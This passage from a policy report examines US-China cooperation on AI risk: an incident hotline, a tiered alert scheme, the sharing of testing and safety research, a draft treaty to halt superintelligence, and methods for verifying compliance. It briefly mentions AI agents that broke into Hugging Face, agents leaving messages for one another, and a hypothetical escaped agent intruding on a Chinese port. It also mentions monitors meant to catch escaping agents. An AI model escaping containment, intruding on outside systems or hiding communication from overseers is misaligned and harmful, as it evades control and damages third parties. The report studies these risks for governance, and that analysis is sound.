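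The public texts do not require either country to investigate, share technical data, shut down a model or refrain from retaliating after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that the countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Yuyuan Tantian lists unsettled questions, including how quickly a government must report, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report.

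The absence of an alert could also mislead. Suppose Chinese defenders trace an intrusion to American computers but receive no alert over the line. The US government may not know about the incident, may think it too small to report, or may be carrying out the attack itself. A clear reporting threshold and a duty to answer questions would make silence easier to interpret. Without them, some Chinese officials might take it as evidence of hostile intent.

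The AI channel lacks the technical arrangements and the notification rule that Washington and Moscow agreed on for nuclear emergencies. Their 1963 hotline agreement specified the equipment, the cable and radio routes, and each government's duty to deliver messages promptly to its leader. A separate 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The superpowers used their hotline for eight years before they wrote that rule, so an AI channel could be useful before Washington and Beijing agree on every definition.

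### The United Nations and rival groupings

Washington and Beijing disagree about whether their dialogue should lead to wider rules. Guo said in September that China wanted the UN at the centre of a fair global system for governing AI and was also willing to keep talking with Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian likewise wanted more countries to have a voice in the discussion. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, so the Miami summit is unlikely to produce new global rules.

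The two countries' positions were closer in 2024, when each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence on opportunities and risks but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a regular forum on the subject, with its first meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can give developers orders, but the panel could still help Washington and Beijing by describing the risks independently of both governments.

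China is also founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which would probably be based in Shanghai. Without American participation, it could not set rules for most of the companies at the frontier. The United States has formed its own group by signing a declaration on AI with nine other countries. When reporters asked about the declaration shortly before the Shenzhen summit, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)).

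### Agreements at different sizes of gap

The United States was ahead in AI at the time of each of these meetings. In May 2024, when officials met in Geneva, Epoch AI's estimate of China's lag was at its peak of 14 months. By September 2026, when the leaders agreed on the incident channel, the latest major Chinese release was Kimi K3, which had been four to five months behind at launch on Epoch's index. An American lead has therefore not prevented agreement. The commitments were more specific when the gap was smaller, but there have been too few meetings to tell whether the smaller gap was the cause.

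The US lead affected what Washington would accept. The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent said American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

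Every commitment so far fits Bessent's distinction. A government can hold talks, send a warning or keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons without slowing its developers, whether it is ahead or behind. The record is therefore good evidence that rivals with different levels of capability can agree on precautions that don't slow development. It provides almost no evidence about whether they could agree to limit capability, because neither government is known to have offered such a limit.

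Washington has also kept trying to widen its lead while it talks. Its new restrictions on AI chips, announced three days before the Shenzhen summit, took effect on the day the leaders met. Xi still called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks. The restrictions may yet prove to have hurt the talks, since no separate dialogue session visibly followed, but neither government has publicly linked the lack of a session to the restrictions.

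## What could an agreement cover?

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover anything from a shared definition of an AI incident to a ban on training more powerful models. China's lag makes little difference to agreements on warnings, testing or action against criminals, which also require the least disclosure. It matters most for limits on development, which could either preserve the US lead or let China catch up. The governments have started with a dialogue and an incident channel. Bessent expects the agenda to grow, and said in November that the need to manage new kinds of risk would increase as the technology advanced, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

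### What can rivals share safely?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which cooperation on safety could backfire:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made them both better behaved and more useful.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country that shares.
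- It could expose other secrets. Two countries that jointly studied how AI might attack a power grid would have to discuss the grid's weaknesses.
- It could give one side a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a flaw in software that both will use.

They conclude that writing shared protocols and researching verification carry less risk than building common infrastructure or developing tests together. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. But they did not try to measure the benefits of each kind of cooperation, and a protocol that contains nothing new to either side may not improve safety much.

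*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find subjects on which the two countries already agree. The documents were collected in April 2024. Agreement was strong that AI should be reliable and that users should know how it works. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, testing and the licensing or registration of models, and weak on privacy, disclosure and "input controls", meaning limits on data or computing power. A cap on training, the most demanding kind of agreement, would be an input control and so would have the least common ground to build on.

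The American half of this comparison is now out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded.

### Warnings, tests and criminals

An incident channel needs a common definition of an incident. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a list: theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. Companies would report such events within about 72 hours.

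The list is a good start for domestic rules, but parts of it would work poorly between rivals. "Behaviour outside intended limits" covers many minor faults. A government would also hesitate to report stolen weights if it suspected the other government of stealing them.

Alert levels could prevent calls about minor faults. Level one might cover failures that stay inside the laboratory, level two those that reach outside computers, and level three those that reach the other country or threaten essential services anywhere. Only level three would require an immediate call. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been level two, and the messages that OpenAI's agents left one another in May level one. Governments set a similar threshold five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, when they adopted a convention that requires a country to give notice of a nuclear accident if its radiation could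 significantly affect another country.

An alert reveals that a model with certain abilities exists, which can help a competitor that is behind decide what to work on. The alert gives away little, though, because the victim of an intrusion usually learns something about the attacker anyway. The United States would probably send more of the early alerts, because its developers reach new capabilities first.

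Exchanging testing methods would reveal more. Testers often look for ways to get the best possible performance from a model, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling models to "think step by step" used to improve their results on many tasks. A good test of whether a model can design a pathogen would also help someone trying to build such a model measure their progress.

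The governments could therefore compare which dangers they test for, how they run the tests and what they do when a model fails, while keeping the most sensitive questions and techniques to themselves. Sheehan proposes a rule of thumb for choosing what to share. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, a country should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety and capability that precisely, but comparing the two still helps in clear cases.

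China would gain more from this exchange in the short run, because its official tests have covered catastrophic misuse less thoroughly. Siddiqui and colleagues found that one state-linked Chinese test listed hazardous chemicals alongside gambling and pornography as a type of forbidden content. American tests checked whether a model would make a weapon easier to build than an ordinary internet search would. If Chinese testers checked for this too, the United States would also be safer. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn in turn from China's system for registering and testing models.

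The choice of delegates also matters. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics.

The lag matters least for joint action against criminals and terrorists, since neither country wants them to have these tools. Xiao considers such action the best place to start. She proposes that the governments identify protected categories of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. They could also make their labels for AI-generated material compatible, which would help investigators trace fraud and fake videos across borders.

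Sharing information about attackers could reveal how a government collects intelligence, so each side would probably share only selected warnings. A list of banned AI attacks would also restrain governments if it applied to their own hackers. Both governments could easily accept a ban on AI attacks against hospitals, but a ban on breaking into power grids would take away an option their militaries may want in a war.

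### Safety research and model weights

The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest research on AI alignment and control. It argues that better methods give no country a lasting competitive advantage, while keeping them secret makes it more likely that someone else will build a system nobody can control. It would even accept the United States publishing alone, because Chinese developers could build American safety methods into the open-weight models that people use around the world.

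The claim about competitive advantage is too strong, because alignment research helps produce models that follow instructions reliably, which customers pay for. Control methods, such as monitors and sealed test environments, are easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues think that jointly evaluating these methods avoids some of the risks of jointly evaluating models. A company could publish a way of catching agents that try to escape without explaining how it made the agents capable.

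China would also gain more than the United States from sharing safety research, at least while American companies publish more of it. In Gan's model of the two countries, catastrophe was much less likely when the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader. The United States would give up some commercial advantage and get safer Chinese models in return.

Protecting model weights from theft looks like a shared interest, and Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about it in both countries' documents. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024), Belfield wrote that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee, but not a leading intelligence agency.

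American companies also fear theft by the Chinese government, so joint work on security would have to be general enough not to show a Chinese intelligence agency where American defences are weak. Bucknall and colleagues suggest standards for encryption and secure hardware, which each side could apply in its own way. Good security would help preserve the gap because the leader has the most to protect, but American companies can improve their security without an agreement. A Chinese company that publishes its weights has only its unreleased models to protect.

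### Military use and open weights

Limits on military AI can be as narrow as the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. The governments could extend that commitment by ruling out cyberattacks by AI agents on nuclear command systems, or by requiring a person to confirm any AI-generated warning before commanders act on it. Such a promise reveals almost nothing about either country's forces.

China's lag hardly affects a promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear decisions, because neither country needs the best model to honor it. The lag would matter more for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, because the country with better AI might give up an advantage in speed. However, the country with the best language models does not necessarily have the best military software or the most drones, so Beijing might have as much to lose as Washington.

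Rules on open weights would mostly affect China. Developers might have to test a model before publishing its weights, delay publication, or keep the weights private if the model exceeded a danger threshold. They would have to disclose some test results, but not how they built the model.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep such restrictions out of the talks, though they want experts to discuss how to make open models safer. They expect Beijing to see the restrictions as a way to hold back Chinese companies, and they note that the Trump administration praised open models for their "geostrategic value" in its July 2025 plan. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing new models exempts Chinese open-weight ones, so Washington would be asking Beijing to restrict models that Washington itself exempts from review.

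A delay in publishing weights may be more acceptable than a ban. Suppose the follower is seven months behind the leader. The leader warns defenders one month after reaching a dangerous capability, and repairs take another 12 months. If the follower publishes its weights as soon as it reaches the same capability, attackers can use them for six months before the repairs are complete. A six-month delay in publication would remove that danger without slowing Chinese research. Moonshot already waited 12 days between selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. Waiting six months would hurt its business far more, because a rival might have released something better by then.

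### Five proposals for pacing

In September 2026, the Center for American Progress proposed five results for the talks that month, as steps towards pacing AI development together:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to slow frontier development.
3. A regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations, with a date for its next meeting.
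4. A joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment and control.
5. A statement by Trump and Xi of their concern about losing control of AI, with a commitment to discuss pacing.

The governments have since agreed on the incident channel, but they have not announced any of the steps that deal specifically with pacing.

The definition in the second proposal would be the hardest to write. The think tank took the phrase "genuine security threat" from the post attacking Anthropic, in which CCTV asked Washington to distinguish such threats from "merely technological competition". A Chinese model that writes better websites is plainly competition. But if a Chinese company published the weights of a model that could break into company networks, American officials might consider it a threat while Chinese officials considered it a successful product. The think tank would start with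 a narrow definition and widen it later.

An agreement could define dangerous models by their test results, but even negotiators who agreed about the danger would argue about the limit, because it would determine who had to slow down first. In the simulated network attack that British and American testers ran in July, the best two American models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 succeeded once. A limit of five successes would have stopped only American companies, while a limit of one would have stopped developers in both countries.

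The working group would explore what the CCTV post called "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Coordinated pacing would also require each government to reveal something about its companies' largest training runs, because a promise to slow down means little if neither government knows what the other side is training.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

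The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The two countries would initially make up the coalition's executive council.

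The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to Belfield, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, 20 times the limit. GCSP suggests 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP as the range for extra scrutiny, so the ban would start at least a hundred times lower. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

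The coalition would also find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips, running low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would pass 10²² in about a week. The rule would make a secret training run above the ban's threshold very slow, but would do much less to stop smaller unapproved runs.

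A limit on computing power would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had originally taken 81 times as much. The draft therefore also bans some research on general-purpose AI, though it allows work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. If a country or company broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but its members could escalate to disrupting the project.

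The authors accept that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones as political support grows. The restrictions would end only when the danger had passed, which might require years of success in solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American technological lead. People could still use existing models, so American companies would keep their better ones, but these companies could no longer use their much larger supply of chips to train more capable models. China would get an equal place on the council and an end to a race in which it is behind, but it would have to stop before matching the best American models.

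Events since November 2025 have made the draft harder to apply. It concentrates on training and warns that a halt must come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use. After that, governments would also have to control how people run the model, which would require more intrusive rules. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already describe unreleased models that are difficult to contain. If they are right, an agreement to halt training now would also have to settle what happens to those models, including whether American companies may keep using them.

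### How the lag affects each subject

| Subject | What each country would do | What it would reveal | Effect of China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions and alerts | Warn the other of serious incidents | That a model has certain abilities | The US sends more early warnings; the ranking stays the same |
| Testing methods | Compare what they test and how | General methods, not the most sensitive tests | China gains more; the US gives up little |
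| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Protect named targets and share warnings | Some intelligence | Very small |
| Alignment and control research | Publish safety methods | Some methods that also improve products | China gains more; the US may lose some commercial advantage |
| Security of model weights | Meet a common standard | The level of protection, not its details | The US has more to protect; good security preserves the gap |
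| Military use | Keep people in charge of named decisions | Very little, if there are no inspections | None for nuclear decisions; uncertain for autonomous weapons |
| Open-weight models | Test, delay or withhold dangerous weights | Some test results | Most of the burden falls on China, but its research can continue |
| Coordinated pacing | Slow down under agreed conditions | Large training runs and computing power | A freeze keeps the ranking; a capability limit stops the US first |
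| Training cap or halt | Stop large training runs and some research | Chip locations and research activity | The US cannot extend its lead, and China cannot close the gap |

As the table shows, the term "safety agreement" is too broad for the argument about lag. An American official could reasonably reject a training cap because it gives up an advantage, but still support everything in the first three rows.

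### What carries over from the Cold War?

Washington and Moscow signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It barred commanders from simulating attacks on the other side's ships and required them to signal their intentions, and the two navies met regularly to discuss incidents. The agreement worked between unequal navies because it dealt with behaviour and did not limit how many ships either country could build.

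An AI version of a naval agreement might require developers to test hacking models only on sealed networks and forbid tests on the other country's live systems. The main difference is that a naval officer can usually see whose ship is approaching, while the victim of a cyberattack may not know who is responsible. Private companies also run most frontier models, so each government would have to make them follow the rules.

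The United States and China already have military arrangements of this kind, including a maritime consultation agreement from 1998. Beijing cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. A political dispute could also close an AI channel, unless the two governments agree to keep it open during such disputes.

More ambitious plans are modelled on nuclear inspection. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would check national rules and help countries share the benefits of AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful nuclear technology. A second treaty would allow only countries with approved rules to import advanced chips. Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods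 that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies.

The bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to apply to AI. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only countries that tested a bomb before 1967. Other members give up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but criticised the treaty as discriminatory and did not join until 1992. A similar AI treaty would offer China chips in return for oversight, but Washington currently denies it those chips to preserve the American lead. Sheehan would refuse to trade chips for safety because he thinks a country that treats safety as a concession will pursue it half-heartedly.

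The closest precedent for sharing safety research comes from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The leader helped its rival because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States could share the designs because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

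Some AI safety tools resemble those locks. An emergency stop for a group of agents, or a rule that isolates a test from the internet, reveals little about how a developer trained its model. Methods that change the model itself are different, because the same training can make it both safer and more capable.

### An incident from detection to response

A simple protocol could combine GCSP's 72-hour report, OpenAI's rule for severe alarms and the emergency contact points that Xiao recommends. Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model when its agents escape through a flaw in widely used software and break into the computers of a Chinese port.

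1. At 2:00 on Monday morning, the company's monitor raises an alarm. Staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, so they stop the test.
2. By 4:00, the company has told a US government contact which computers the agents reached and whether any copies may still be running.
3. At 5:00, Washington alerts Beijing. It says that the intrusion was an accident, gives the addresses of the affected computers, describes how to block the agents and names an engineer who can answer questions. It does not explain how the company built the model.
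4. Beijing confirms the message within an hour, and the port disconnects the affected computers. Chinese investigators find one more that the company had missed and report it.
5. By 2:00 on Thursday, 72 hours after the alarm, Washington sends a fuller account of the cause and the repairs. Experts from both countries later review what happened.

The first warning has to arrive much sooner than the full report because a port could suffer serious damage in three days, and Chinese officials could decide they were under attack. The warning lets them check details such as whether the addresses match their own records and whether the intrusion stopped when Washington said it did. They still cannot completely rule out that Washington is disguising an espionage operation as an accident.

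The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a victim's government should also be able to start the protocol. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July, 11 days after the agents broke in. Hugging Face had published its account on 16 July. If a victim's government could have asked that day whether the agents belonged to one of the other country's companies, and the other government had to check within 72 hours, an answer would have been due by 19 July.

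The same steps would work for an accident at a Chinese company. They would work less well if a criminal used a downloaded Chinese model, because Beijing might be able to contribute only what Moonshot or Z.ai knows about how its model behaves. That knowledge could still help defenders recognise and block the model.

For the protocol to work, people who understand the model must be able to reach people with the authority to act. Companies and universities have most of the knowledge, while governments manage the crisis, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Regular practice calls would show whether the right engineers and officials could reach one another outside working hours.

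### Two countries or many?

Which countries need to join depends on what the agreement covers. An incident channel needs only two governments, and a small group can discuss sensitive tests more freely. An agreement to screen orders for dangerous genetic material needs many more countries, because an attacker can choose the least careful supplier. Rules on open weights would eventually have to include every country whose developers can build a dangerous model.

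MacCarthy and Schonander would start with talks between two countries and later expand them into a network of specialist regulators. An international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024, but it left out China. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep any wider forum purely advisory, whereas Belfield's proposed agency would check whether countries follow the rules.

Scher and colleagues think a halt by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too, they expect the next closest developer to take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. By halting together, the two countries could therefore gain valuable time, but not the decades the draft treaty envisages. About 18 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China, and a long halt would have to cover those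 chips too.

Some groundwork for a wider agreement already exists. GCSP points out that South Korea, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates have adopted rules or frameworks for advanced AI, and that China and South Korea both use thresholds near 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the most powerful systems. If Washington and Beijing matched their definitions to these, other countries could join later without starting again.

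## Could each side check that the other was complying?

The United States and China could check some promises today with inspectors, satellites, spies and informants. They could not yet reliably check a limit on training, because they would have to find almost all the large groups of AI chips and establish what those chips were doing, and engineers are still testing many of the tools for this. China's lag gives Washington time to catch a Chinese violation but does not protect Beijing in the same way if the United States cheats.

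### What each promise would require

A hotline needs almost no verification, because either government can test the line by calling it. A promise to delay the release of open weights is easy to check, since anyone can see when a developer publishes them. A promise to test hacking models only on sealed networks is harder to check, because outsiders would have to look inside a company's laboratory. If the promise concerns a model's test results, outsiders also need proof that the company tested the same model it uses.

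A ban on large training runs requires the most. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four tasks:

1. Confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the declared code and data.
2. Confirm that those models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test.
3. Confirm that known data centres are not doing undeclared work.
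4. Confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

The fourth task is the hardest to finish because inspectors can never prove that they have found every secret site. Companies' own reports would not be enough for any of the four tasks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that American, European and Chinese rules already require developers to report on their systems, but that this does not replace outside checks.

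### Counting and locating chips

The simplest method needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how each country would declare its AI data centres and list the chips in them. Inspectors would then visit, check a random sample against the list and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. The sample can be small. If 5 percent of the listed chips were missing, checking 60 at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors would learn how much computing power each country has and where it is, without needing to see any models or code.

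New chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

A trusted server could also check a chip's rough location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, because it reveals little besides a rough location. The method works only if each chip can prove its identity with a secret key that nobody can extract, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined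 government.

None of these methods finds chips that a country never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider finding such chips the part of verification most likely to fail. Using data from Epoch AI, they report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but had matched only 15 percent to a specific building. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

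Analysts can recognise a large data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. In the analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten use, this method reliably detected sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and either country could conceal larger ones. This is a single study, and because it relied on public information, intelligence agencies may do better.

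The smallest chip cluster that satellites can detect determines which limits a country could break in secret. Running low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the scale at which some countries' rules begin to apply. They would pass the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in little more than a day. Countries therefore can't rely on satellites to verify a very low limit and would need a nearly complete count of the chips.

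### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can audit computing time. The operator declares every job, the inspectors check a selection, and they add up the hours to see whether the unaccounted-for time is enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, which supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 28 million chip-hours, or 39 percent of that. Inspectors could rule out such a run by accounting for a little over 61 percent of the month's chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only 0.4 percent, so they would have to account for more than 99.6 percent. If the operator could spread the run over a year, the share they could leave unaccounted for would be a twelfth as large in each case.

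Inspectors can check a declared job by repeating a randomly chosen part of it and comparing the results. They need the operator's code and data to do this, so they would work on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both countries have secured against leaks. Nobody has yet built one that both governments accept.

Devices outside the chips could supply further evidence. A network tap copies the data that chips exchange during a job, so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that turns this traffic into cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could keep the fingerprints without seeing the traffic and use them later to check whether the operator's records are genuine. Power meters provide less information, but they help inspectors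 estimate the chips' total work.

Another approach is to make forbidden work impractical. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering users' questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but would be very inefficient at training a large model together. This approach seems especially well suited to rivals because inspectors would need to see the cables and switches but not the code.

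The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. Security features could make a chip run only approved software and keep a protected log of its work. They could also let a tester run a safety test on a model without seeing the model or showing the test to its developer. Some of Nvidia's chips already have basic versions of these features. However, each government would have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and would suspect the other side of building in a hidden flaw.

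### Employees, inspectors and spies

Anyone working on a large secret project might reveal it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. He points to the American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could set up secure reporting lines quickly, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal or frightened those people were. In China, an employee who reported a state project to foreigners would risk prosecution for espionage, and an American working on a classified project would face a similar risk. Both governments would need to make such reports legal in advance.

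Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials separately and look for contradictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. It also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever used that power, so governments may be reluctant to use such a right even when they have it. Inspectors could also be based permanently at a site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's have been at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

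Each side's intelligence agencies can monitor the other without its consent by intercepting messages, recruiting informants, and tracing payments for chips and electricity. Nuclear treaties from 1972 onwards accepted this kind of monitoring and barred each side from interfering with the other's. Intelligence is the main way to find an undeclared project, but publishing the evidence may reveal how a government got it. If the government keeps the evidence secret, the other side can dismiss the accusation.

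### Why combine six layers?

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers, three technical and three that depend on people. The table combines their assessment with Scher and Thiergart's estimates of build times.

| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Undeclared work on a particular chip | Basic versions exist; secure new chips need at least two years | Models, data and code, if the security fails |
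| Network taps | Traffic that does not match the declared work | Designs and pilots | Models and training methods, if the raw traffic leaks |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated jobs | False declarations and missing computing time | Unsolved technical problems; needs trusted clusters | Code and data from the jobs that inspectors repeat |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Could start soon | Trade or military secrets, if reports are too broad |
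| Interviews | Contradictions and admissions | Could start soon | What staff know, and who they are |
| National intelligence | Hidden projects and false declarations | Already in use | The spying government's sources and methods |

Physical inspection supports several layers, because somebody has to install the devices and make sure nobody tampers with them. Satellite images and public records can supplement all six.

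Baker and colleagues designed each of the six layers to be able to verify compliance by itself if fully developed. None is reliable enough yet, but several imperfect methods can be strong together. If each layer had only a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 88 percent. In practice, some would fail together. For example, a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. This is a good reason to combine human methods with technical ones, since a power meter works even if every employee is loyal, and a disloyal employee can expose a hidden flaw in a chip.

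The scheme covers thousands of chips working for several months. That would catch the largest training runs, but small experiments would escape it.

### How much would inspectors see?

Governments may refuse inspections that could prove they are complying, because the same inspections could reveal their secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare for this reason. Gan's model includes the cost of monitoring but not the danger of exposing secrets, so it probably makes agreements look easier than they are.

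The two countries would have different secrets to protect. American companies have more advanced models and methods, and a Chinese inspector who learned how they worked could help China close the gap. Chinese companies would fear that a full list of their chips would show Washington which ones they had smuggled or rented, and where to tighten its export controls. Both militaries would want to keep their data centres off any list.

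Verification tools can reduce this problem by giving inspectors only the answer they need. For example, a device might report only that no training run exceeded the limit. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, likewise asks how independent checks can work without exposing model weights or trade secrets. People on both sides are interested in this solution, but the two governments have not adopted it.

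Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. An agreement signed soon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one signed in several years, when devices might do more of the checking. The earlier agreement would be technically possible, but harder for both governments to accept.

Verification can also give too much power to whoever runs it, because some devices that monitor a chip could switch it off. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown, so that neither government could use the system to disable the other's computers.

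### If progress comes from ideas

The draft treaty also bans some research, because better methods of building AI would weaken a limit on computing power. Scher's 2026 paper examines how governments could verify such a ban. He cites a study of the methods used to build Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

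The prospects for checking compliance are better than that figure suggests. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models, so researchers eventually need large data centres to test them. If inspectors monitor those data centres, they can review the training code for methods that were unknown when the ban began. A secret team could still have good ideas but would struggle to use them at scale. Fairly few people, probably tens of thousands, are also able to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

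He lists 28 measures, including some that support compliance without directly checking it. Whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees would be easy to introduce. Companies known to do advanced research could also register their plans in advance, and an AI system could scan their code and report only possible violations to inspectors. Inspectors would have to confirm that the system was given all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

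Automated research would weaken many of these measures. Today a secret project needs both skilled people and chips, but if AI systems did the research, it might need only chips. It would have fewer employees who might blow the whistle, and anyone who obtained a capable model could copy it. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest challenge. Governments would have fewer legal and moral objections to constant surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers, but they can monitor only the systems they know about.

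A badly designed ban could also harm legitimate science. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression. Searches and workplace surveillance seem especially easy to abuse in this way, while whistleblower programmes carry less of this risk.

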